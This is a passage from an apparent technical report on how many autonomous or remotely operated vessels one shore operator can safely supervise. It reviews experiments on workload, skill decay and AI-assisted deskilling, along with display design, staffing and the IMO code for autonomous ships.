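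A more serious problem with the comparison is that operators with one ferry had fewer than ten other boats to monitor, while those with three ferries had fifteen. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of supervising more ferries from the effect of a busier canal. In practice a larger fleet often meets more traffic, but the result doesn't prove that three ferries in a quiet canal would be harder to supervise than one in a busy canal.

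Even operators who took over in time did not always do it well. Cheng and colleagues called a takeover adequate if both boats were still more than about 15 metres away, the combined length of the ferry and the boat. Using a statistical model, they estimated the chance of an adequate takeover at 69 per cent with 60 seconds available and 20 per cent with 20 seconds. Ten sessions ended in a collision before the operator took control, and three ended in a collision afterwards.

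The model also gives an operator supervising three ferries a 31 per cent chance of failing to take over properly. That figure is an average across trials in which half the emergencies allowed only 20 seconds and half came without a message. A real fleet would have a different mix of emergencies, so an owner can't use 31 per cent as a forecast.

Monitoring for 30 minutes may matter more than the takeover times suggest. Cheng and colleagues found that monitoring that long was related to how close the boats were when the operator took control, although they don't report a simple pattern. A 2023 preprint of the Veitch experiment reported that monitoring time affected performance in combination with time pressure. It also reported that gamers did better than navigators in some combinations involving the number of vessels, but the published paper concluded that neither group excelled. I would not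 rely much on results that changed between versions.

### What more vessels do to workload

*Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships* (Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues, 2023) describes two simulation exercises in which gamers and navigators rated their workload higher with three ships than with one. The design of the display affected how well navigators understood the situation, and some designs were particularly hard for novices. A fleet size that is manageable with one display may therefore be too large with another.

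For the Leiden University master's thesis *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, Arholm (2019) had 13 men with maritime experience supervise one, three or six cargo ships in a simulator at the Dutch institute MARIN. Each man did four half-hour sessions. Something went wrong in three of the sessions: another ship broke the collision rules, a vessel suddenly appeared on the chart, or a rudder failed. The console had no audible alarms because Arholm didn't want people to rely on them.

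| | One vessel | Three vessels | Six vessels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (higher is harder) | 1.80 | 2.58 | 2.66 |
| Awareness rating (higher is worse) | 1.82 | 2.55 | 2.61 |
| Average reaction time | 37 seconds | 25 seconds | 52 seconds |

The increase in ratings from one vessel to six was statistically significant. Most of it came between one and three vessels, perhaps because having to divide attention at all matters more than dividing it further. Operators with three vessels reacted fastest on average, but the differences in reaction time weren't significant. The number of vessels also didn't significantly affect how closely operators passed other vessels.

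With four or five people in each group, only a very large effect would have shown up, so these results don't show that supervising six ships is as safe as supervising one. In one of the incidents, the average passing distance was about 200 metres with one ship, 56 with three and 37 with six. That difference may be chance, but it is a reason for caution when planning a fleet.

People who felt more aware also thought they had performed better, but in the incident where Arholm could check this, their ratings had no significant relationship to how far they stayed from the other vessel. Faster reactions were significantly associated with a greater passing distance. A company that asked its operators whether they could cope with another ship would mainly learn how confident they were.

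### Six ships on paper

MUNIN proposed making each operator responsible for six ships. According to Arholm, the operator would actively monitor each ship for 5 minutes and then passively monitor all six for 30. If the operator checks the ships one at a time, each gets 5 minutes of active monitoring an hour. A ship at 18 knots covers about 16 nautical miles in the other 55 minutes.

That may be enough in mid-ocean if the alarms work. Porathe, who helped to draw up MUNIN's framework, writes that an operator would monitor "up to six ships during relaxed conditions". People can easily leave out the condition when they repeat the number. Six is a maximum for quiet periods, so a centre that gives every operator six ships needs somebody else to take some of them when work gets busier.

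The MUNIN project did little to test whether one operator can supervise six ships. Arholm notes that the project's report doesn't explain how the six-ship figure and the monitoring routine were chosen or tested, and that it marks the results as inconclusive. *From desk to field* describes trials of MUNIN's shore control system with four master mariners and a ship's engineer. The trials were meant to find weaknesses in the system, and they found gaps in how it supported operators' awareness. Five participants are too few to establish that one person can safely supervise six ships.

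### Three ships at sea

Practice has advanced more slowly than MUNIN envisaged. The Massterly trial is part of a project that Kongsberg Maritime and the shipping group Wilhelmsen launched in November 2024. Workboat365 reports that the project received approval in July 2025 to operate one vessel from shore and expanded to two vessels per operator that October. In February 2026 it finished internal testing and began a trial with three: the container ship Yara Birkeland and the ASKO vessels Marit and Therese.

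The ships have had crews throughout. In the first three-vessel shift, Kenneth Vestly, a technician at the operations centre, coordinated with the bridge teams aboard. The project has moved one person from the bridge to shore, but the remaining crew can look out of the window, report a strange noise and take control themselves. Vestly said that "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work", and that the job would otherwise be quite lonely.

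In the fan-out formula, a crew makes neglect time longer and interaction time shorter. It also reduces the time a problem goes unnoticed, which was the largest source of waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. If the operator overlooks a problem on one ship while talking to another, the bridge team on the overlooked ship will probably notice it or call the centre. The same operator would lose all these benefits with three uncrewed ships, so success with crews aboard can't justify the same ratio without them.

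Moving from one vessel to two and then three is still sensible, because it lets the company learn how long routine calls take and where its procedures fail while people on the ships can correct mistakes. The project is also working on simpler fleet displays, including "traffic light" indicators that need little attention. These could help an operator find a ship in trouble faster, but only if that ship's light changes when it should.

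Christensen and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that they knew of no published demonstration of one operator reliably supervising several vessels, with acceptable performance, in realistic conditions. Massterly's three-vessel trial began two months later, but the published account doesn't provide such a demonstration because it includes no response times, workload measurements or number of interventions.

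### Why an uneventful trial proves little

Suppose an event that disables all three vessels in a trial happens once every two years on average. A 100-day trial would then have an 87 per cent chance of ending without one. If none occurred, the trial would look equally successful whether or not the operator could have coped. The company would have to continue the trial for about six years to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one such event, and a single event would show only how one operator did on one day.

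A quiet trial provides good evidence about ordinary work. Over 100 days, the company would see hundreds or thousands of routine calls, enough to measure how long they take and how often two overlap. It could use those figures in a queueing model to estimate the waits with a fourth vessel. But if no storm or outage occurred during the trial, the vessels' calls would look independent in the data. The model would then underestimate the waits when one event makes several vessels call at once, which is when the operator is most likely to be overwhelmed.

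Researchers can make three vessels fail together in a simulator as often as they like, so a company doesn't have to wait for a storm. Neither the ferry experiment nor the Leiden study describes a test in which one cause disabled the whole fleet.

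## How monitoring erodes operators' skills

Operators whose vessels seldom need help get little practice at intervening. If an operator then takes control of a vessel and handles it badly, there are three possible reasons, which people often confuse.

An operator who handles a vessel poorly may have lost alertness during the watch, which isn't a loss of skill and can be reversed by a break. Or the operator may once have had the skill and lost it through lack of use. This takes weeks to years, and rest doesn't restore the skill. Or the operator may never have learned the skill, because the software has always done the work. If new operators don't learn it, the workforce loses the skill as experienced people retire.

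A company can use a simulator test at the start of a shift to tell whether an operator's poor performance comes from fatigue or a lack of skill. An operator who does badly when rested has a skill problem, and an earlier test result would show whether they lost the skill or never had it.

### Which skills fade fastest

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from studies in which people trained on a task, went without practice and were then retested. Performance fell by an average of 0.75 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores spread) on physical tasks and 1.15 on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person after the gap would do worse than about 77 per cent of newly trained people on a physical task and about 87 per cent on a cognitive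 one.

Accuracy also declined more than speed, with a loss of 1.00 compared with 0.32. An operator who is out of practice may therefore respond promptly but wrongly, which a test of reaction time wouldn't reveal.

The size of these losses is less certain than their order. About 88 per cent of the data came from laboratories. The losses also didn't grow steadily with time. They averaged 1.01 after gaps of one to seven days but only 0.65 after gaps of one to three months, probably because the studies used different tasks. The figure for gaps of more than a year comes from only three results. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a similar analysis of research relevant to workplaces, found an average loss of only 0.38, so the laboratory figures may be too high for working professionals.

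The best guide to how quickly skills fade is *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which draws on 1,344 results for skills that involve movement. Without practice, people lost half of their gains from training after about 6.5 months when tests measured accuracy, and after about 13 months when they measured speed. Ship handling may differ from the average task, but judging by these figures, a yearly refresher seems rather late.

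### Airline pilots in a simulator

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation. They flew some stretches with the automation on and others with parts of it switched off. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the flight or something else.

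The pilots could still fly by hand, although only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that tells the pilot how to steer, switched off. During the arrival, they did not make significantly more errors by hand than with the autopilot, and they made few errors on the approach, which they flew only by hand. The exception was the missed approach, a busy phase in which the pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away. In that phase, pilots strayed from 38 per cent of their assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 6 per cent in the other.

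The 16 pilots had much more trouble keeping track of the flight without the navigation computer. Fifteen could tune the older radio equipment, so they hadn't forgotten how to work it. But seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, six did not fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed all three phases without a navigation error.

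The researchers also disabled the warnings that normally identify a faulty instrument, and introduced three faults. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what to do. When one altimeter lagged, five pilots never compared it with the others, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings went wrong, 15 pilots followed them until the stall warning sounded, and eight of them triggered it between 4 and 13 times.

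Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once, so they can't show that anyone had got worse. A pilot who flies by hand every day might also struggle with three false airspeed readings. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer did measure a change, in an experiment published in 1971, and their results support Casner and colleagues' interpretation. They trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but they had become significantly worse at tasks such as recalling procedures and visualising their position.

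Monitoring ought to help pilots keep these mental skills, because they can follow and check the computer's work. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, and Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had lost the skill because they had stopped following the automation. But easily distracted people might make more errors in any cockpit, without having lost any skill.

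These results qualify Bainbridge's prediction that an expert who only monitors will lose both manual skill and knowledge. Knowledge seems to be more fragile, provided the person learned the manual skill well. A former ship's officer who takes over a vessel may steer smoothly but in the wrong direction, or accurately follow a faulty compass. The side-to-side swinging that Bainbridge expected is more likely from someone who never learned to steer properly.

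Porathe doubts that remote operators who have long since lost their ship-handling skill could steer entirely by hand. He suggests simpler controls that let them set a heading and a speed, or drag waypoints on a chart, to get around a group of fishing boats, for example. Operators would no longer have to steer by hand, but they would still have to decide where the vessel should go. That decision depends on the skills that lasted worst among pilots, who retained their manual control best.

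### Colonoscopy before and after AI

A study of doctors includes the earlier measurement that the pilot study lacked. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

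| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

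The study was observational and compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the fall. The workload, for example, increased. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that busier or more tired doctors might have found less. The last row of the table fits his explanation, because detection with AI was also a little lower than before the AI arrived, though that difference could be chance. A few doctors may also account for much of the fall, which was 15.1 points among the five female doctors and 2.9 among the 14 men.

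Osmani also doubted that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The number of examinations supports his doubt, because the doctors did almost as many without AI after its arrival as before, so they can't have been short of practice. If the AI did cause the fall, it probably did so by changing their habits. Doctors used to seeing growths marked on the screen may search less thoroughly when they work without the AI.

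van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, call this kind of change "skill reallocation". Doctors pay less attention to what the tool does reliably and more to other parts of the job. The letter argues that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the ability to work when the tool is missing or wrong.

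By contrast, a Japanese study found that doctors' detection without AI did not fall over three years, and that it improved among those who had been best at it before. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at one centre. It was also observational, and the centre had AI in only half its rooms, so its doctors kept working without it as well. In *Reply to Henry and East*, published in February 2026, the Japanese team says that studies of the question differ too much to settle it. The Polish team calls its own work "hypothesis-generating".

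An operator who relies on software to mark small boats on the camera picture could develop the same habit that the Polish doctors may have developed. The first night without the software would then be risky, even if the operator practised steering every week.

### How often an operator gets to practise

Suppose an operator supervises three vessels, each of which needs help once every 10 days on average. The operator is on duty a third of the time, and so handles about one of the three calls for help that come in every 10 days. If one call in 20 needs hand steering, the operator steers by hand about once every 200 days.

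An operator would go an average of 200 days between calls to steer by hand. That is roughly 6.5 months, the time in which people in the 2025 analysis lost half their gains in accuracy. If the calls come at random, about 16 per cent of operators will go a whole year without steering by hand. Better software that halved the number of calls would double the average gap to 400 days.

Operators would get more practice at diagnosing problems, because nearly every call needs some diagnosis. But many of those calls would be false alarms or familiar faults, which wouldn't prepare them for a fault they have never seen.

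Giving each operator more vessels would bring more practice, but less attention for each vessel.

| Vessels per operator | Average time between hand-steering events | Attention available for each vessel per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 days | 60 minutes |
| 3 | 200 days | 20 minutes |
| 6 | 100 days | 10 minutes |
| 20 | 30 days | 3 minutes |

An operator would have to be in charge of 20 vessels, far too many to supervise properly, to steer by hand once a month. Real emergencies are also a poor way to learn, because the operator gets one attempt, with other people's safety at stake, and may never find out whether a different action would have worked better. A company that wants its operators to keep their skills has to arrange practice separately.

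### Ship sense and operators without sea time

Porathe also expects operators to lose their "ship sense", a mariner's feel for how a vessel is moving and how it will respond. Ship sense depends partly on physical cues that operators ashore lack, but also on knowing what those cues mean, which former mariners can still remember ashore. When a ship's heading swings back and forth on the screen, a former officer who has often felt waves from astern may recognise their effect, while an operator who has never been to sea may see the number change without knowing why.

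There is some evidence that inexperienced navigators can be slow to notice a false position. For *Future of Maritime Autonomy*, Palbar Misas, Hopcraft and Tam tested 60 navigation students in groups on a simulated ship's bridge, making the ship's GPS position drift by 300 metres every two minutes. The students took eight minutes on average to notice, and by then the position was wrong by 1.2 kilometres. They could have seen the error earlier, because the radar picture no longer matched the coastline on the electronic chart. Several groups didn't think of using the radar or the gyrocompass to check their position. Students who had spent less time at sea also said they trusted digital systems more.

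The researchers expect that experienced mariners would have checked sooner, but they had no experienced group for comparison. Experience doesn't guarantee prompt checking. The Royal Majesty's professional officers failed to notice for more than 33 hours that their GPS position was wrong.

In the Norwegian ferry experiment by Veitch and colleagues, gamers did about as well as navigators at taking over a small, slow ferry on a canal. This suggests that sea time made little difference to that task, but it doesn't show that operators don't need sea time. Everyone took over in time when they had 60 seconds, so the easier trials could not have revealed a difference. The collision trials also didn't test whether anyone could diagnose an engine fault from an odd set of readings or bring a large ship through a gale, tasks in which the navigators' experience might have mattered more.

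The comparison also can't show how either group would perform after five years of monitoring. That would require testing the same remote operators repeatedly over several years. The ferry experiment and Arholm's study of cargo ships used short simulator sessions, which can't measure a change that takes months. Arthur and colleagues, Casner and colleagues, and Budzyń and colleagues didn't study people who supervise vessels, so applying their findings to an ROC is an inference. The inference seems fairly safe for fault diagnosis, which pilots and operators both do from instruments, but less safe for steering, because using a joystick with a delayed picture is unlike handling an aircraft's controls.

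### Simulators, manual control and time at sea

Companies have three main ways to maintain operators' skills, and each preserves something different. The intervals in the table are rough guesses based on general research on skill decay, not findings about remote operators.

| Method | What it preserves | What it misses | Possible interval | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator practice | Fault diagnosis and emergency responses | The feel of a real ship | Half a day every three months | Two working days a year per operator, plus the simulator |
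| Manual control of a real vessel | Steering, and a sense of the link's delay | Rare faults | A short spell every week | Less attention for other vessels, and a small added risk |
| Rotation to sea | Ship sense | Skill with the shore console | Two months every two years | About one extra operator for every 12 |

Three months is about half the time it took people to lose half their gains in accuracy. Aviation rules already treat some skills as fading faster than others. Casner and colleagues explain that US pilots may fly alone by sight after almost two years without flying, but the limit is six months for flying by instruments, which demands more thought.

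What operators practise in the simulator matters as much as how often they practise. Seven of the 16 airline pilots said they at least sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings in regular training, but they handled the three faults no better than the rest. The researchers suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. A shore centre should therefore change the fault each time and not announce it. Its simulator should also use the same screens and alarms as the real console. In the analysis by Arthur and colleagues, skills declined by 0.94 standard deviations when the test conditions matched the training and by 2.07 when they did not, although only four results came from conditions that differed. The simulator needn't always be expensive, as there is good evidence that desktop simulators can help pilots maintain mental skills, which seem to fade fastest.

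Practising manual control is useful only if the operator does it without the help that would be missing in an emergency. Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-flying with the flight director on probably isn't enough to maintain pilots' skill at reading their instruments. Similarly, an operator who steers by joystick while the software displays a recommended heading is practising steering but not choosing a heading. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule practice with the AI off, and to record how well doctors do with and without it. An ROC could do the same in open water, with a colleague watching the other vessels, and use the records to check whether any operator was getting worse.

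A cheaper option is for operators to work out the next manoeuvre themselves before they look at the software's plan. This exercises the skills that fade and needs no extra equipment. But it depends on operators staying attentive to automation that seldom fails, and according to the pilot study, people may not be able to improve much at that.

Going to sea is the only one of the three that can give ship sense to an operator who never had it, but it is also the most expensive. If each operator spends two months in every 24 aboard a ship, a centre that needs 12 operators ashore has to employ about 13. Their skill with the console will fade a little while they are away, so they should have a simulator session when they return. Officers get regular practice in handling a ship that calls at a port every few days, but an officer who spends two months watching an autopilot cross an ocean gets little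 more practice than an operator ashore.

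## Design, staffing and rules that reduce these failures

Practice keeps operators able to intervene, but they may still not know which mode a vessel is in, or be too busy with one call to answer a second. Designers, employers and regulators have other remedies for those problems. Most help with one or two of the failures but make another somewhat more likely.

### Displays that show mode, control and intentions

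Mode confusion should be the easiest failure to reduce by design, because the vessel's computer already has the information the operator lacks. Gusev and colleagues at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology built a shore workstation that displays this information to the operator. Christensen and colleagues, who used the workstation in their harbour trials, describe a layout that makes the camera picture most prominent, shows the mode and who has control, and makes the controls respond predictably.

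For the invented survey boat, which switched to holding position after a lost link, such a display might read "Holding position since link returned, 14:02. Stick moves boat 5 metres." The operator would learn of the change, and what caused it, before touching the stick. The label has to come from the vessel's own report of its mode and show how old that report is. If the console instead repeats the operator's last command, the label will be wrong whenever the vessel changes mode by itself, and operators who have relied on it for months will be slow to doubt it.

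An operator can know the mode without knowing whether the software is about to do the right thing. Researchers call a display transparent if it shows what the automation has detected, what it plans to do and why. For example, an operator who saw that Seahawk's software had classed a crossing cargo ship as "overtaking" could step in before Seahawk missed its turn.

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* collects similar ideas from 100 studies published between 2015 and March 2025. These ideas include charts that mark how closely ships will pass and displays that show which collision rule a manoeuvre follows. The review also cites evidence that people are more stressed and make worse decisions when their picture of the situation differs from the one the machine is using. This evidence is a good reason to show operators the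 machine's picture, but it doesn't establish that any particular display helps them catch the machine's mistakes.

Explanations also take time to read. Eight seconds of reading matters little when the cargo ship is 25 minutes away, but it is 40 per cent of the 20 seconds that some operators had in the Norwegian ferry experiment. It seems sensible to keep the plan always on screen and show the reasons only on request.

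A fluent explanation can make a bad decision look sound. Researchers testing a display for this effect would have to plant mistakes in the software's decisions and count how many of them operators catch with and without the explanation. Self-ratings wouldn't measure the effect, since they largely reflect confidence.

### Approving each action or stepping in by exception

A designer can make the software wait for the operator's approval before each manoeuvre, or let it act unless the operator intervenes. Requiring approval is meant to keep operators in the loop. Endsley and Kiris's car navigation experiment gives this some support, since intermediate levels of automation, including approval, slowed people less than full automation did.

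Requiring an operator to approve every turn becomes unworkable as traffic builds up. Suppose each proposed turn takes one minute to check. Three vessels that each propose a turn every 15 minutes need 12 minutes of checking an hour. Six vessels in busy water that each propose one every 5 minutes need 72 minutes of checking an hour, so the operator must either fall behind or approve turns without checking them. An operator who approves turns unchecked is as far out of the loop as before approval was required, but the log will still record that a person approved every turn.

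Having operators step in only by exception avoids this queue, but they can object only to what they notice. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, even people with the most automated display overlooked some of the work left to them.

One compromise is for the software to ask for approval if there is time, and otherwise act without it. Seahawk's software could propose its turn 20 minutes before it would meet the cargo ship, wait up to five minutes for an answer, then turn anyway and notify the operator. This gives the operator a real decision on a quiet watch, and the vessel still turns if the operator is too busy to answer. But operators will soon learn that the vessel turns whether they answer or not, and may stop answering. A company could check for this by counting how many proposals go unanswered when the operator has nothing else to do.

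### Automation that adjusts to the operator

Adaptive automation shifts tasks to the computer when the operator is overloaded and returns them when the watch is quiet, so in principle it counters both overload and boredom.

In an early test published in 2004, Kaber and Endsley varied how much of the time automation helped with a demanding main task while people also monitored a second display. People monitored the display better when the automation was on for more of the time. But their awareness and their performance on the main task depended mostly on how the work was divided between person and computer, so adjusting the timing did not make up for a poor division of work.

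An adaptive system also needs a way to tell how busy the operator is. The transparency review proposes a display that estimates the operator's state in real time and uses the estimate to decide what to explain and when. It lists brain activity among the possible measures, though few operators would want to wear the sensors for a whole shift. Counting clicks is easier but can mislead, because an operator who isn't clicking may be idle or may be working out what is wrong with a thruster. If the computer handed a task back to the operator at that moment, it would interrupt the diagnosis.

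Software that shifts tasks to and from the operator as workload changes also makes mode changes that the operator didn't start. If it hands back collision avoidance for one of three vessels during a lull and the operator misses the message, nobody is avoiding collisions for that vessel. The software should keep each task until the operator accepts it. A simpler scheme would give operators some route planning or steering at a fixed time in each watch. This wouldn't reduce overload, but it might relieve boredom without surprise mode changes.

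### Why decision support creates dependence

A decision support system warns the operator, explains a situation or proposes an action. It is mainly meant to reduce late intervention, and the ferry experiment gives good reason to use one. When operators supervised three ferries and had only 20 seconds to take over, most did so in time if they got a message, and none did without one.

The same result shows how an operator can come to depend on the message. A company that tests its centre with the message working may conclude that three ferries are manageable and give every operator three. If the message then fails, even a skilled and alert operator may be unable to manage them. This dependence comes from the number of vessels, so refresher training can't remove it.

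Habit can make the problem worse, as it may have for the Polish endoscopists. Decision support also tends to fail when the sensors that supply it fail, which is when the operator needs it most.

A centre could repeat its tests with the support switched off. The worse of the two results should determine how many vessels each operator supervises in waters where they may have only seconds to act. Using the better result would be reasonable in open water, where an operator still has several minutes to act if a warning is lost.

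### A fallback that gives the operator time

The vision-language system that Christensen and colleagues published in December 2025 chooses a cautious manoeuvre to give the operator time to catch up. Its AI model, which interprets both images and text, is too slow and expensive to run continuously, so a small, fast program compares the camera picture with what the vessel has encountered before. This program raises an alert and starts the model only if something looks unusual. The model then picks from numbered manoeuvres that other software has drawn on the picture, all of which keep the vessel on the water.

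The researchers compared the model's choices, each decided by a majority of three answers, with simple rules such as holding course or keeping to starboard, which consider the positions of objects but not what the objects are. The model did better, although people rejected about a third of its choices. Models that answered in under 10 seconds kept most of the slower models' understanding of the scenes. At 3 knots, a vessel travels about 46 metres in the 30 seconds the model took in the live trials, but only 15 metres in 10 seconds.

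The system can also fail in a new way, because the larger model examines only the pictures that the fast program marks as unusual. If the fast program misses a diver's flag, the operator gets no alert. The evidence that the fast program works at sea comes from a few examples. Both programs and the operator also rely on the same cameras, so salt on a lens could block the view for all of them.

Christensen and colleagues want such systems to help one person supervise several vessels, but they tested only one vessel. If six vessels needed the operator at the same time, as in the earlier example, the last would have to stay safe for 24 minutes before the operator had finished with it. The team's simulations of fire scenes covered one minute. A vessel might hold position for 24 minutes in a quiet harbour, but a single short manoeuvre can't keep it safe for that long in moving traffic.

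### Whether better AI removes the ironies

In Bainbridge's account, operators are left with the tasks the designer could not automate. For uncrewed vessels, these used to include responding to a burning boat or a diver's flag, because the right response depends on what the object means as well as where it is. AI models can now handle some of these cases and are improving quickly, so any list of tasks that only a person can do is likely to go out of date.

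Better AI may leave operators with fewer but harder cases. Suppose a centre gets 100 calls a month, 95 routine and five hard. If the AI improves enough to resolve 90 of the routine calls and one of the hard ones, nine calls remain, four of them hard, so the hard share rises from 5 to 44 per cent. The operators face nearly as many hard calls as before, but they have lost most of the easy ones that gave them practice.

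This also has some advantages for operators. When almost half of all calls are serious, they have much more reason to respond quickly than when only one in 20 is. If the AI can also keep the vessel safe for half an hour, the operator has time to consult an engineer or another captain about a hard call. Better AI seems more likely to reduce the need to take over in a hurry than to relieve the other parts of Bainbridge's problem.

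It helps less with mistakes that nobody has noticed. The harbour system alerts the operator whenever it acts, so a person will at least look at a poor choice. But a company that came to trust the system might switch off alerts for situations the system usually handles well. Operators would then get no alert when it made a mistake in those situations, and would have to find the mistakes by watching software that is nearly always right.

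As long as safety depends on a person catching the AI's errors, the irony of automation arises less often with better AI, but it remains. It disappears only when a vessel can reach a safe state and stay there without help. An operator would still have to get the vessel moving again, but a slow response would cause delay and expense rather than a collision.

### Pairs, breaks and reserve operators

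A second person at the console reduces the risk of a lapse, but each may assume that the other is watching, and both may look away at once, as the crew did before the Baltimore collision. A centre can reduce this risk by naming one person as the lookout for the next half-hour and giving calls, logs and routine alarms to the other.

The two could then swap roles. This should provide some of the relief that a break gave Mackworth's observers, though not a complete rest, because the second person is still working. Neither person would take over without already knowing the situation.

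Replacing the operator altogether allows a proper rest but takes more time. An eight-hour shift with a change every half-hour has 15 changes, which add up to 75 minutes of overlap if the outgoing and incoming operators share five minutes each time. Changing every two hours reduces this to three changes and 15 minutes, but each watch is then long enough for most of the vigilance decrement to occur. The ferry experiment was too short to show which is better.

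A centre needs reserve operators for when several vessels need help at once, because pairs and breaks do little in that situation. The transparency review distinguishes between a backup operator, who follows the incoming information and decides whether to take over, and a passive one, who waits for an alert from the system that help is needed. A reserve operator who is already following the fleet costs more, because they can't do other work, but should need less time to catch up.

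The table uses the earlier example of six vessels that call at the same time. Each needs four minutes of work and will be in serious trouble after 10 minutes.

| Operators | Vessels helped within 10 minutes | Time each vessel must be able to wait for all six to get help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 minutes |
| 2 | 4 | 12 minutes |
| 3 | 6 | 8 minutes |

More staff and longer-lasting fallbacks can therefore partly replace one another. A company needs two people for this emergency if its fallbacks last 12 minutes, and three if they last 8.

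These figures assume that everyone starts immediately. A reserve who takes three minutes to reach the desk would finish with one vessel at minute 7 and the next at minute 11, a minute too late. The operator and the reserve would then help three vessels in time, not four. They also need a rule for who takes which vessel, or both may answer the same call.

### Limits that change with traffic and mode

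The ferry experiment suggested that a safe limit depends on the shortest time the operator may have to act. That time changes with the traffic and the vessel's mode, so the limit should change too.

The limits below show how such a scheme might look. They are guesses, and a centre would need to test its own.

| Situation | Shortest likely time to act | Possible limit per operator |
|---|---|---|
| Following a route in open ocean, with a tested fallback | Tens of minutes | Six, with a reserve on duty |
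| Following a route in moderate coastal traffic | Several minutes | Two or three |
| Following a route in a narrow channel or port approach | Under a minute | One |
| Remote steering | Continuous control | One |

An operator whose limit drops from three vessels to one has to hand the other two to somebody else. A good time to start would be when a vessel travelling at 12 knots is 6 nautical miles from a busy strait, half an hour before it enters. If the operator waits until the strait is crowded, the transfer adds work when they are already busy. The trouble aboard the John S. McCain began with a poorly executed transfer of control in traffic.

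### What the international code requires

The IMO's code for autonomous ships covers most of these remedies, though in general terms. The IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) contains the adopted text. The code is not mandatory, but the IMO invited governments to apply it from 1 July 2026. The IMO currently plans to bring a mandatory version into force on 1 January 2032, after collecting data on how the first one works.

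Even a mandatory version of the code with the same scope would not cover many of the vessels relevant to this report. The code applies to cargo ships and excludes warships and government ships on non-commercial service, so Seahawk, the Lake Erie research vessel and the Stockholm passenger ferry all fall outside it.

**Oversight.** Operators should be able to understand what the system reports, check its decisions where appropriate, and override it. Each ship should have a human master who is responsible for it in every mode. The code also calls for operators to have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situation awareness, but it doesn't define "ample", so a centre could argue that 20 seconds is enough.

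Under another clause, operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from automation without risk to the outcome. Hardly anyone could meet that standard after hours of monitoring. A rule based on Porathe's readiness levels, which vary the expected response time during a shift, seems more realistic.

The 2024 draft of the IMO code, quoted by Christensen and colleagues, called for people to be able to override the navigation system "at all times". The adopted text calls for this from the places where people can control navigation, which is more realistic because nobody ashore can override a ship whose link is down. The override should also be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. Independence is probably the most valuable of these, because a stop command won't work if it has to pass through software that has crashed.

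Under the code, only one location should be able to control a function at a time, and displays in the centre and aboard should show which one it is. Transferring control between locations should never leave the ship uncontrolled. These rules address the confusion among the McCain's crew, although the code would not have applied to a destroyer.

Where practicable, each situation should produce only one alert, which should help the operator understand the consequences. The earlier power fault would produce one alert instead of four. If a console displays alerts from several ships, the operator should be able to sort them by ship and pass a ship's alerts to another desk. The system should treat an abnormal situation that affects more than one ship as an alarm. This helps operators recognise a common cause, but the code doesn't specify how many operators should be available to deal with it.

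The adopted text keeps the draft's rule that a ship outside its operational envelope enters a fallback state. The owner has to show that this state prevents the situation from getting worse, and some ships may need more than one fallback state. Operators should also get an alert if the ship can't enter a fallback state.

Under the code, a ship should be able to anchor "autonomously or remotely" in a fallback state. Because of the "or", a ship whose anchor works only by remote command would satisfy this clause but could not anchor after losing its link. Another clause calls for machinery that can tolerate a lost link, which ought to lead designers to fit an automatic anchor, but a single explicit requirement for one would be safer.

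**Manning.** IMO set no limit on how many vessels one operator may supervise. A centre needs a safe manning document for each ship, and if it runs several ships, it also needs a master plan for watchkeeping. Every national authority that issued one of the documents must approve the plan. IMO's code allows each ship only one master at a time but doesn't specify how many ships one master may command, or whether one operator can fill a post on several ships at once.

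If a centre approved for one ship adds a second, the code says a review of the original assumptions "may be necessary". The review should instead be mandatory, because a second ship changes how the operator divides their attention even on a quiet day.

The code reasonably leaves out a universal number and lets authorities set variable limits. Manning has to cover degraded states and emergencies as well as normal running, and the manning document should address each mode of operation. The suggested format for describing a ship's limits includes a maximum number of other ships within six nautical miles. An authority could easily tie a staffing requirement to that figure but is not required to.

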